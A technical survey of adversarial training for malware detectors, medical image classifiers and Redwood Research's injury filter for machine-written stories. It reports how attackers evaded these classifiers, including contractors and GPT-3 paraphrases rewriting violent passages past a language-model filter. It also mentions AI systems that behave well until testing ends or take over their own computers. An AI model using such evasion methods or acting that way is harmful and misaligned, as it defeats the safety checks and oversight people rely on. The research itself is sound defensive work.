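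The 85% false positive rate was measured on an unusually hard set of harmless files. David Evans and two colleagues at the University of Virginia had built a program that automatically altered malicious PDFs and opened each version in a virtual machine to check that it still did harm. For all 500 files they started with, the program found versions that evaded the detector. The researchers then retrained the detector on such files. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Evans, 2017) reports false positive rates on two sets of harmless PDFs. One was a standard collection, and the other apparently consisted of the files that had supplied parts for the altered malware.

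| Detector | Files that apparently supplied parts | Standard collection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained once | 78% | 30% |
| Retrained twice | 85% | 53% |

A false alarm rate of 53% on ordinary files is still far too high. *Classifiers Under Attack*, an earlier talk by Evans (2016), reports that retraining without new harmless files cut the evasion rate from 100% to 49%, but the detector then flagged 77% of harmless samples. Adding new harmless files to the training data brought false positives back to 0% but evasion back to 100%. Accuracy on the usual test set was 99.83% in all three cases, so that test revealed neither problem. The detector seems to have become more robust by treating the parts borrowed from harmless files as signs of malware.

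Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to training against an attacker who can change a file without limit, and so can make malware look almost exactly like a harmless file. They instead limited how many main branches of a PDF's internal structure the attacker could alter. Their retrained networks had false positive rates of at most 0.15%, compared with 0.07% for ordinary training.

However, this protection is narrower. The best of these networks, trained on both inserted and deleted branches, caught 84.6% of malicious files when a gradient attack could insert material in one branch, but only 0.6% when the attack had no limit. A later section covers Chen and colleagues' main proposal, training with a proof of robustness.

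### What a false positive rate means for a scanner

Half of the programs in Al-Dujaili and colleagues' test set were malicious, but a scanner on an office network sees mostly harmless files. Let $\pi$ be the share of files that are malicious, $D$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $F$ its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then:

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

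The table applies this formula to two of their networks and to an imaginary detector that catches all malware but has a false positive rate of 85%. The middle column assumes that 10% of files are malicious, the share that *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) treats as realistic for Android apps. The last column assumes that one file in 10,000 is malicious.

| Detector | Real alarms, 50% malicious | Real alarms, 10% malicious | Real alarms, 0.01% malicious |
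|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.8% | 55.5% | 0.11% |
| Random rounding | 88.9% | 47.0% | 0.08% |
| 85% false positives | 54.1% | 11.6% | 0.01% |

Suppose the scanner checks a million files, of which 100 are malicious and none have been altered to evade detection. The ordinary network catches 92 of the malicious files and raises about 82,000 false alarms. The network trained with random rounding catches 94 and raises about 118,000. Adversarial training therefore adds about 36,000 false alarms and two or three detections. If the attackers alter their malware, the ordinary network may catch none of the 100, while the adversarially trained network catches between 65 and 94, depending on the attack.

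Neither network would be usable at this base rate. The hypothetical detector would raise 850,000 false alarms, and people would soon switch it off. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. A rise of 3.6 percentage points in the false positive rate therefore matters far more in a malware scanner than a similar loss of clean accuracy does on CIFAR-10.

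### Changes to features and changes to programs

Al-Dujaili and colleagues altered lists of program features rather than the programs themselves. This can result in a list that no working malware could produce. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens with PDFs. An unrestricted gradient attack reduced their neural networks' average accuracy to 0.62% on the altered feature lists. They then turned 495 of these lists back into PDF files. When they counted an attack as successful only if the file was still malicious, average accuracy rose to 94.25%, because most of the apparent evasions no longer worked as malware.

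Training on impossible inputs may also waste the defender's effort. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, tested this on a machine-learning model from a commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program did during 150 seconds in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious software. The report includes the files the program opened and the commands it ran. The researchers collected reports on 8,600 harmless programs and 17,600 malicious ones.

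The researchers first listed the changes an attacker could make to a finished program without breaking it. The attacker could add entries of any kind to the program's report and replace most kinds, but could not remove any. A second program then learned by trial and error which of these changes made malware look harmless. After each of 15 rounds of attacks, the researchers retrained the detector on both original and altered reports. For the final test, they trained a new attacker from scratch and used files they had set aside. An average report has about 1,000 entries, so the limits of 1,000 and 2,000 changes were generous.

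| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based changes | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Realisable changes | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Gradient-based training gave almost no protection, while training on realisable changes stopped nearly every attack. A version of the model that also identified the malware family showed the same pattern.

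The result is narrower than it looks in the table because the malware came from only three families, and the final attacker could make only the kinds of changes that the detector had trained on. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove a theorem that links robustness to the success of the best possible attacker. But an attacker that learns by trial and error may not be the best possible one, so the 0.0% figure is still an estimate.

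They also give no false positive rate. If the test files had the same mix as the whole collection and every error was a false alarm, an accuracy of 99.1% would mean a false positive rate of about 2.7%, or 27,000 false alarms per million harmless files. The true rate could be far lower.

Chen and colleagues cite evidence that gradient-based training against feature changes can also make a detector robust to real attacks. Whether it does probably depends on how closely the feature changes resemble the changes attackers can make.

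Tsingenopoulos and colleagues edited the sandbox reports instead of the programs, because running every altered program in the sandbox would have increased training time from 45 hours to about seven years. They checked on a few real programs that such changes were possible. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Gradient-based changes can be computed afresh for each training batch, but altered programs have to be made beforehand. The researchers made theirs by attacking the undefended detector, so the examples could not adapt as the detector changed. Whether a program evades a detector also depends on the detection threshold, so they attacked at three false positive rates and pooled the results.

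### A gain in clean accuracy

Clean accuracy rose slightly in the antivirus study, though Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note that the retrained models had also been trained for 15 more rounds. *RoMA* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain on a different task. Its network takes the raw bytes of a malicious Windows program and predicts which of 18 hacking groups made it. The attacker wants another group to be blamed, and may change only bytes that do not affect how the program works.

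RoMA finds altered programs with a single gradient step, helped by a pool of 50 reusable patterns of change that it learns during training. Its loss has four parts:

$$L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{altered}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{contrast}} + 0.3\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)$$

The first two terms are the usual losses on the original and altered programs. The contrast term makes the network's internal representations more similar for programs in the same group and less similar for programs in different groups. The last term is the one TRADES uses to keep predictions stable.

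| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.06% | 1.72% |
| Single-step | 87.87% | 10.33% |
| Four-step PGD | 89.59% | 36.85% |
| RoMA | 91.00% | 80.13% |

RoMA also took less than half as long to train as four-step PGD. Without the pool of patterns, its accuracy under attack fell to 14.16%. Without the contrast term, its clean accuracy fell to 84.42%, well below that of ordinary training. The gain in clean accuracy therefore seems to depend on the contrast term, which might have helped the ordinary network too. The gain is also small, about 12 of the 1,272 test programs.

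Sun and colleagues tested RoMA only with attacks that use gradients, so they can't rule out that the network partly hides its gradient. Because every program in the data is malicious, the study can't measure a false positive rate. It shows that a classifier can be made robust without losing accuracy at telling one group's malware from another's, which is a different problem from separating malware from harmless software.

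### Attackers who learn new changes

All of this training assumes that the defender knows what an attacker can do. McFadden and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails, using Android malware and changes that keep the program working. They trained one detector against their own learned attack and another against an older one. Both attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against the first detector. The second was more than five times as vulnerable to the newer attack, although both attacks used the same kinds of changes. As Al-Dujaili and colleagues had also found, a weak search during training left gaps. Protection also weakened when the attacker could use kinds of changes that the defender had not trained on.

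Harmless software and malware also change over time, so detectors need regular retraining on new files. In the same study, ordinary updates restored a hardened detector's accuracy on new software but reduced its robustness. An update method designed to preserve robustness maintained both.

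## Medical image classifiers

Unlike malware detectors, classifiers that read medical scans have few likely attackers. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) suggest two hypothetical ones: someone making a fraudulent insurance claim, and a drug company that wants a tumour to look smaller. Differences between hospitals' machines and settings alter scans far more often than attackers do. Han and colleagues argue that adversarial training can make these classifiers robust without making them less accurate, and can also make their decisions easier for doctors to check.

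### Two sets of normalisation parameters

Their method changes batch normalisation, a common component that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Each layer of the network has many channels, and each channel responds to one kind of pattern. Batch normalisation takes a channel's response $h$, subtracts the average response $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

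$$\hat{h} = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, the network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of images. It also keeps running averages of both, which it uses after training.

An attack changes these responses. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that responses to attacked photographs had larger averages and variances than responses to clean ones. Suppose a channel's responses average 2 on clean scans, with a standard deviation of 1, and 3 on attacked scans, with a standard deviation of 2. Before scaling and shifting, a response of 4 is normalized to 2 with the clean statistics and 0.5 with the attacked ones. In a batch that is half clean and half attacked, it becomes about 0.9, which is too low for a clean scan and too high for an attacked one.

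Xie and Yuille used separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images and shared all the other weights. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack from 20.9% to 38.3%, close to the 39.2% of a network trained only on attacked images. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) used the same method to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Han and colleagues applied it to scans. With $\nu_c$ and $\nu_a$ for the normalisation parameters used on clean and attacked images, and $\theta$ for the shared weights, their objective is:

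$$\min_{\theta,\,\nu_c,\,\nu_a} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,L(\theta,\nu_c;\,x_i,y_i) \;+\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\nu_a;\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)\right]$$

The loss still gives equal weight to a clean term and an adversarial term, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' mixture. PGD takes ten steps within a budget of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is slightly more than one grey level out of 255, and about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

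To explain why this might preserve accuracy, Han and colleagues expand the worst-case loss for a small budget. Leaving out the smaller terms, it is:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

Adversarial training penalises a network when small changes to the pixels change its loss sharply. If the network has only one set of normalisation parameters, this can also suppress its response to faint but useful details. If it has a second set, so that one set, $\nu_c$, is used only for clean scans, the penalty doesn't act on $\nu_c$, and the network can stay more sensitive when it processes those scans.

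The separate averages may not be the main reason the method works. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10 to test the effect of separating the averages and standard deviations, the scales and shifts, or both. A network that shared both had 7.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one that separated both had 46.2%. Separating only the scales and shifts gave 44.6%, and separating only the averages and standard deviations gave 43.0%. When they doubled the budget, separating only the scales and shifts still matched the full method, but separating only the averages and standard deviations did much worse.

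### Diagnostic performance

Han and colleagues trained the same type of network on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans, and set aside a fifth of the MRI and CT images for development and testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

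The table shows some results from Han and colleagues' 2020 preprint. Ordinary adversarial training clearly lowered AUC on MRI and CT, and lowered it less on the much larger X-ray collection. When they used two sets of normalisation parameters, they found no significant difference from standard training.

| Scan and finding | Standard AUC | Dual AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CT, malignant tumour | 0.952 | 0.955 |
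| MRI, partly torn knee ligament | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| MRI, completely torn knee ligament | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| X-ray, fluid around the lungs | 0.912 | 0.931 |
| X-ray, pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| X-ray, collapsed lung | 0.865 | 0.791 |

Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the networks are equally good. The X-ray test set had only 202 images, and the threshold for significance was p < 0.001. The drops for pneumonia and collapsed lung missed that threshold but would matter in a clinic if they were real. For collapsed lung, the share of cases caught fell from 71.4% to 56.9%, which would fit a change from five to four cases caught out of seven. The researchers also split the MRI and CT data by slice and patch, so images from one patient could have been in both the training and test sets, which would make every network look better.

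Networks with similar AUCs can also make different errors. On CT, the dual network missed 10.7% of malignant patches, compared with 15.4% for the standard one, but its false positive rate was 12.2% rather than 6.7%. Han and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each network, so these differences probably come more from the thresholds than from the training.

A test on 22,433 X-rays from another institution is more convincing. In that test, the dual network performed almost as well as the standard one, though it was slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

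### Accuracy or robustness

A network with two sets of normalisation parameters, one for clean images and one for attacked images, has to use one of them for each new scan. Han and colleagues credit the clean set with preserving accuracy and the attacked-image set with providing robustness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and robustness with each set on CIFAR-10. With the clean set, the network had 94.9% accuracy on clean images but only 0.1% under AutoAttack. With the attacked-image set, it had 82.8% on clean images and 46.2% under AutoAttack.

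If medical networks behave the same way, a hospital that uses the clean set gets standard accuracy and almost no protection. Xie and Yuille point out that nobody knows in advance whether an image has been attacked. A second classifier could choose the set, but an attacker could try to fool that classifier too. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* avoids the choice by using the second set only during training. Han and colleagues' results therefore don't show that a single deployed classifier can be both robust and as accurate as a standard one.

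A later study with some of the same researchers found no extra benefit from the dual method. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on microscope slides, then tested them on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. The strongest of their three main PGD attacks made changes that people could not see, and it reduced a standard network's AUC from 0.960 to 0.429. A network with ordinary adversarial training had an AUC of 0.954 on unaltered slides and 0.932 under the attack. The dual version had 0.946 on unaltered slides and was no more robust.

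A vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, kept an AUC of 0.827 under the same attack without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised this to 0.906 but reduced its AUC on unaltered slides from 0.958 to 0.938. The choice of network can therefore provide some protection, though far larger changes still fooled every type of network that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested.

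### The radiologists' ratings

Han and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training makes a network's decisions easier to understand. They drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the loss. Six radiologists rated the maps for 100 images of each type on a scale from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous match).

| Scan | Standard | Adversarial, one set | Adversarial, two sets |
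|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The maps were much better than with standard training, but even the best were still mediocre. On the rating scale, 2 means a doubtful match and 3 means a definite but partial match. For X-rays and CT, ordinary adversarial training produced most of the improvement.

One radiologist also rated maps from networks trained with random noise. On X-rays, these maps scored 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for maps from adversarially trained networks. This suggests that extra variety in the training images accounts for only part of the gain. Han and colleagues say it is not yet known whether such maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

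### Scanner differences, noise and contrast

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists common sources of variation between hospitals, including scanner make, image reconstruction software, compression and patient position. In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, changing the slide scanner reduced a tissue classifier's F1 score for moderately abnormal cells from 0.71 to 0.39. The F1 score reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

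In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) give the best recent evidence that adversarial training helps with such variation. They trained networks on five medical datasets using TRADES with a budget of 4/255, then tested them on images altered by noise, blur, compression and changes in contrast. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of each class's accuracy, on two of the datasets.

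| Images | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | TRADES | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | TRADES | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images in every dataset except one, which contained pneumonia X-rays. Mouton and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues and found that fragile features alone gave accuracy well above chance on all five datasets. This helps explain why adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

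These results come from images of only 32 by 32 pixels with artificial corruptions. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the ordinary networks on similar corruptions, which might have closed part of the gap.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, did make that comparison, for changes in contrast. Adversarial training alone left X-ray and ultrasound classifiers sensitive to these changes. This is unsurprising, because a moderate contrast change can move a pixel from 0.80 to 0.95, thirty times the budget that Han and colleagues used. Training on images with altered contrast handled the problem better. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues then combined the two approaches:

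$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\!\left(p(x),\, p(x_{\text{aug}}),\, p(x+\delta^*)\right)$$

Here $x_{\text{aug}}$ is a copy of the image with its contrast or other properties altered, and JSD measures how far the three predictions are from their average. This loss was best or second best in most of the comparisons. It lowered clean accuracy somewhat on ultrasound, but not on X-rays or mammograms. The test used the same kinds of contrast change as the training, so it provides little evidence about robustness to unanticipated changes.

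In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) left four pretrained X-ray networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each, using clean images and copies altered by attacks, noise, brightness or contrast. For the network whose performance had dropped most on altered images, average AUC on those images rose from 0.58 to 0.68. But that network's original classifier had an AUC of only 0.65 on clean images, so here too, some of the gain probably came from better training in general.

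*MedFM-Robust* (2026) suggests that generic image changes are a poor substitute for medical ones. Nine of the 15 changes that most reduced the performance of networks for outlining organs and lesions were specific to medical imaging. More varied training data is another remedy. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a study in which adding synthetic lesions to the training images raised AUC at outside hospitals from 0.836 to 0.933.

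### Small lesions and rare diseases

With a budget of 4/255, an attack can erase a lesion up to eight grey levels brighter than the tissue around it by darkening the lesion and brightening the tissue. Like the invalid images in CIFAR-10, such scans could train the network to give wrong answers, in this case false alarms. None of the recent studies above measured accuracy by lesion size, so it is unknown how often this happens.

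*No Surprises* (2020) searched for changes to the lesion itself. It used PGD to adjust a generator of synthetic lung nodules until the detector responded less to them, then trained the detector on these nodules and on attacked scans. The detector became more robust on types of nodules that were rare in the training data.

There is more reason to expect adversarial training to reduce accuracy on rare diseases. Han and colleagues found that both adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable than the standard network on pneumonia, which appears in only 2.4% of the X-ray collection. They suggest that there were too few cases, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness can require more examples.

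Outside medicine, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *TAET* that an existing adversarial training method designed for unbalanced data still did poorly on the rarest classes. One common class also did poorly, so rarity was not the only cause. Part of their remedy is to average the loss over classes instead of images. With two classes, this would raise the weight of the pneumonia images from 2.4% to 50%.

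### Whether to use it in a clinic

The case for adversarial training is strongest when the person supplying a scan gains from a particular result, as in an insurance claim or a drug trial. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites accuracies of 25.6% on CT and 6.4% on MRI for standard networks after changes of about one grey level. A hospital that takes, stores and reads its own scans faces less risk, and can protect the files from tampering without losing diagnostic accuracy.

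In tests by Mouton and colleagues, standard networks got almost nothing right under attack, while robust ones had between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy. These figures allow a rough estimate of when adversarial training is worthwhile, assuming every error is equally harmful. If it lowers accuracy by 2 points on ordinary scans and raises it by 60 on attacked ones, it prevents more errors than it causes only when attackers have altered more than about 3% of scans. If it lowers accuracy on ordinary scans by 12 points instead, that share rises to about 17%, and few hospitals are likely to face so many attacks.

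Natural variation is common enough to matter, but by the same calculation, the robust network would be better overall only if corruptions like those in the test affected more than about 24% of the retinal scans or 37% of the tissue slides. A hospital that expects such variation should first try training on varied scans and realistic distortions, and compare the results on scans from its own machines. If it still chooses a dual network for protection against attacks, it should judge that network by its accuracy on each disease with the normalisation parameters for attacked images.

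## A filter for descriptions of injury

Someone trying to get a violent passage past a text filter can replace every word of it, as long as readers still recognise the violence. Neither a budget per pixel nor a list of permitted program features can describe all these possible changes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well adversarial training could protect a classifier from such an attacker. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting filter, which was meant to catch every injury in machine-written stories. Another group later used the same data to test a method that perturbs the numbers inside the classifier instead of the text.

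### A task where every miss counts

In Redwood's task, a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. The classifier then estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the program discards the sentence and the model writes another. An injury has to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also count.

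The injuries stand in for disasters that a more powerful AI system might cause. Ziegler and colleagues use "high-stakes reliability" to mean doing the ordinary job well without a single catastrophic failure in use. They assume that people can recognise a failure but cannot check everything a deployed system produces. For example, contractors might label tens of thousands of passages, but not hundreds of millions.

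The researchers measured how many injuries the filter missed in ordinary stories and how long it took a person looking for a miss to find one. Ziegler told the podcast host Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that these measures loosely correspond to two ways a deceptive AI system could pass its tests and fail later. It might misbehave at random, but so rarely that testing would probably not catch it, or it might behave well until something in its input reveals that testing is over.

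### The case against small perturbation sets

Ziegler and colleagues let attackers rewrite a passage however they liked, as long as its last sentence still introduced an injury. Most earlier research had studied attackers who receive a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that these rules match almost no real threat. They looked for a product or service that attackers could fool only with undetectable changes, and found no convincing case. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate it. Spammers often compose an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A vandal who wants to confuse a self-driving car could knock over a stop sign instead of subtly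 altering it, which is the attack researchers often cite.

A limit on the size of a change is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to see but changes many pixel values a lot. Robustness within the limit may not extend beyond it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its limit of 0.3 per pixel. They changed only the background and left the digits readable, and accuracy fell to 0%.

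Gilmer and colleagues also argue that a defence that lowers clean accuracy should count as making a system less secure. An attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which they call the "test set attack". This is easier when the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument in the same paper. He argued that whether attackers can easily find and repeat errors matters more than how many errors exist, so developers should estimate how often attackers will be present. In one comparison on ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing was better than an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure assumed a ten-step attack, and longer attacks later broke the released model, so the true break-even point may be much higher or may not exist.

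Attackers of the injury filter work under what Gilmer and colleagues call a content constraint. They may submit any text that describes an injury, just as a spammer may send any message that contains the advertisement. This freedom makes training harder because people have to label every attack. A program can assume that a photograph's label is still correct after a tiny change, but only a reader can tell whether an injury still occurs in a rewritten story.

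### Three rounds of attack

Ziegler and colleagues started with DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 304 million parameters, and trained it on 166,210 labelled passages. About 10% of these described injuries. To make the classifier less likely to miss injuries, they counted passages labelled "unsure" as injurious and repeated injurious passages up to five times.

The researchers then collected attacks in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages while watching the classifier's score, and could submit a passage once its score fell below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased earlier attacks, and the researchers kept the versions the classifier accepted. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. People labelled the passages from every round.

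| Round | Passages added to training | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrase | 12,514 | 21% |
| With the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included all the attacks so far. They removed an equal number of ordinary passages to keep the training set the same size. By the end, attacks made up about 11% of it.

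This is adversarial training in the looser sense, but Ziegler and colleagues also tried changing the loss. Cross-entropy falls by the same amount when the predicted probability of a real injury rises from 1% to 2% as when it rises from 50% to 100%, since both changes double it. With a threshold of 2%, only the first change affects the filter's decision. They tried several losses that gave more weight to changes that matter at the threshold, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like those trained with cross-entropy. They also tried to train a language model to write useful attacks and failed, though this idea worked better in guard models covered later.

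All four classifiers, including the baseline, were trained with scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT), which slightly perturbs the numbers that represent the words. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of adding the collected attacks to SiFT.

### The time needed to find a failure

For the main test, contractors used the tool to rewrite injurious passages until the score fell below the filter's threshold, which was much stricter than the 5% limit used to collect training data. The contractors did not know which classifier they were attacking. Other contractors checked that each rewritten passage still introduced an injury. A smaller experiment measured attacks without the tool. The table gives the average number of minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

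| Attack | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed, both with and without the tool, but the tool cancelled most of that gain. An attacker with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, while an attacker without it had needed 20 minutes to fool the original. Neither delay would deter someone with a strong reason to get a passage through.

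The final classifier caught most of the rewritten passages that had fooled earlier versions. The passages that fooled it also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so they shared most of its remaining weaknesses. The injuries it missed also seemed less blatant, but the only evidence for this is one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier.

### How the strict threshold hid the usual cost

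Ziegler and colleagues tested the four classifiers on 100,033 ordinary passages, 2,447 of them injurious, and found neither the usual loss of clean accuracy nor a clear rise in false positives. The table's last column shows how often raters preferred the filtered story to an unfiltered one, counting ties as half. A score of 50% means the filter did not harm the writing.

| Training data | Injuries missed | False positive rate | Story quality |
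|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Plus attacks by hand | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Plus attacks with the tool | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

For each classifier, the researchers chose the lowest threshold that hardly affected story quality. The thresholds were about 0.2%, so the filter discarded a sentence if the classifier estimated more than a 1 in 500 chance that it introduced an injury.

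Most of the filter's reliability comes from this caution. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences introduced an injury. With the original classifier as the filter, an estimated 3.0 in 100,000 accepted sentences did. After three rounds of adversarial training, the estimate was 2.2 in 100,000, a difference well within the margin of error. The original classifier missed only two injuries in the whole test, so it was almost impossible to measure an improvement or a decline.

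The threshold was practical because a story generator can respond to a false alarm by writing another sentence. In use, the filter rejected 50% to 60% of the proposed sentences, so the generator needed a little over two attempts on average. A filter on messages between people could not reject so many. In the test, the final classifier flagged about 26,000 passages, and only about 9% of them introduced an injury.

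A small increase in false positives is also easy to overlook when a classifier already flags a quarter of harmless passages. At the same threshold, the classifier trained on paraphrases missed the same number of injuries as the original but flagged 2.3 percentage points more of the harmless passages, an increase that would matter in a malware scanner. The final classifier flagged slightly fewer harmless passages than the original, so there was no steady trend, and chance differences between training runs could explain the changes.

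Ziegler and colleagues also compared the classifiers at thresholds of up to 10%, where misses are more common, and still found no noticeable drop in performance. A small drop would not have shown up at the strict threshold, but any drop may have been slight.

### A more negative verdict

Ziegler had already told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". A harsher assessment appeared under Ziegler's username in September 2022. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, dmz (2022) wrote that the team had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on ordinary stories or eliminated blatant failures. The team also regretted that its first announcement had been misleading about how much it had achieved.

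Two follow-up checks supported this conclusion. In the first, a researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage that opens peacefully, then describes a man's eyes exploding and his instant death. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of introducing an injury, which was low enough to pass.

The second check showed that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted passages harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. dmz suggests that the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples. This could also explain why adversarial training had no visible downside, since training that barely changes how a classifier scores attacks may also barely change how it scores ordinary stories.

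The way the team collected attacks probably contributed to the weak results. The team told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had cut a throat the day before. The classifier therefore had few blatant failures to learn from. Many contractors also reused a few simple tactics, and the team updated the classifier only once while the contractors were using the tool.

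dmz suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' writing. If so, the doubled attack times overstate its robustness to other attackers, much as accuracy on FGSM images overstated the robustness of networks trained on them. The proposed remedies were to reward contractors for blatant examples and to retrain after many small batches, so that old tactics would soon stop working.

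dmz also criticised the task itself. A classifier can miss an injury simply because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes. The disasters that worry the team would instead require a capable system to do something skilful, such as taking over the computers it runs on. A better task would count only vivid descriptions of injury and train the story generator itself to avoid them. A weak generator would then rarely fail, and one that could write such descriptions should also be able to learn to avoid them.

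Some replies questioned how much the blatant failure showed. Quintin Pope gave the same passage to GPT-3, which got it wrong when asked directly but right when told to work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas, a co-author of the paper, answered that the researchers had built the passage to fool their own classifier. A fair comparison would measure how easily the same tool could find failures in GPT-3.

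Nathan Helm-Burger thought the new verdict might be too harsh, because an unfinished project is not necessarily a failed one. dmz had not called the method a failure either, since poor choices in training could explain the results. In a later review, the user habryka called the project reasonable and praised the team for correcting its earlier claims. When asked why the work had ended, dmz said that the team would learn more quickly from simpler tasks and that the proposed changes would have meant starting almost from scratch.

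### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

The contractors took many months to collect about 19,000 attacks, whereas PGD can make new ones for every training batch. But PGD needs inputs that it can change by small amounts, so it can't work on words directly. A language model first turns each word or piece of a word into an embedding, a list of numbers that PGD can change slightly.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, developed one of the standard methods for this. FreeLB starts at a random point near the embeddings $X$ of a text and takes $K$ steps that raise the loss, as PGD does. At each step, the program also records the gradient for the model's weights, which costs almost nothing extra because it has to compute the gradient for the embeddings anyway. After the last step, it updates the weights once, using the average of the recorded gradients. This approximately minimises:

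$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{\delta_t \in I_t} L(\theta,\, X+\delta_t,\, y)\right]$$

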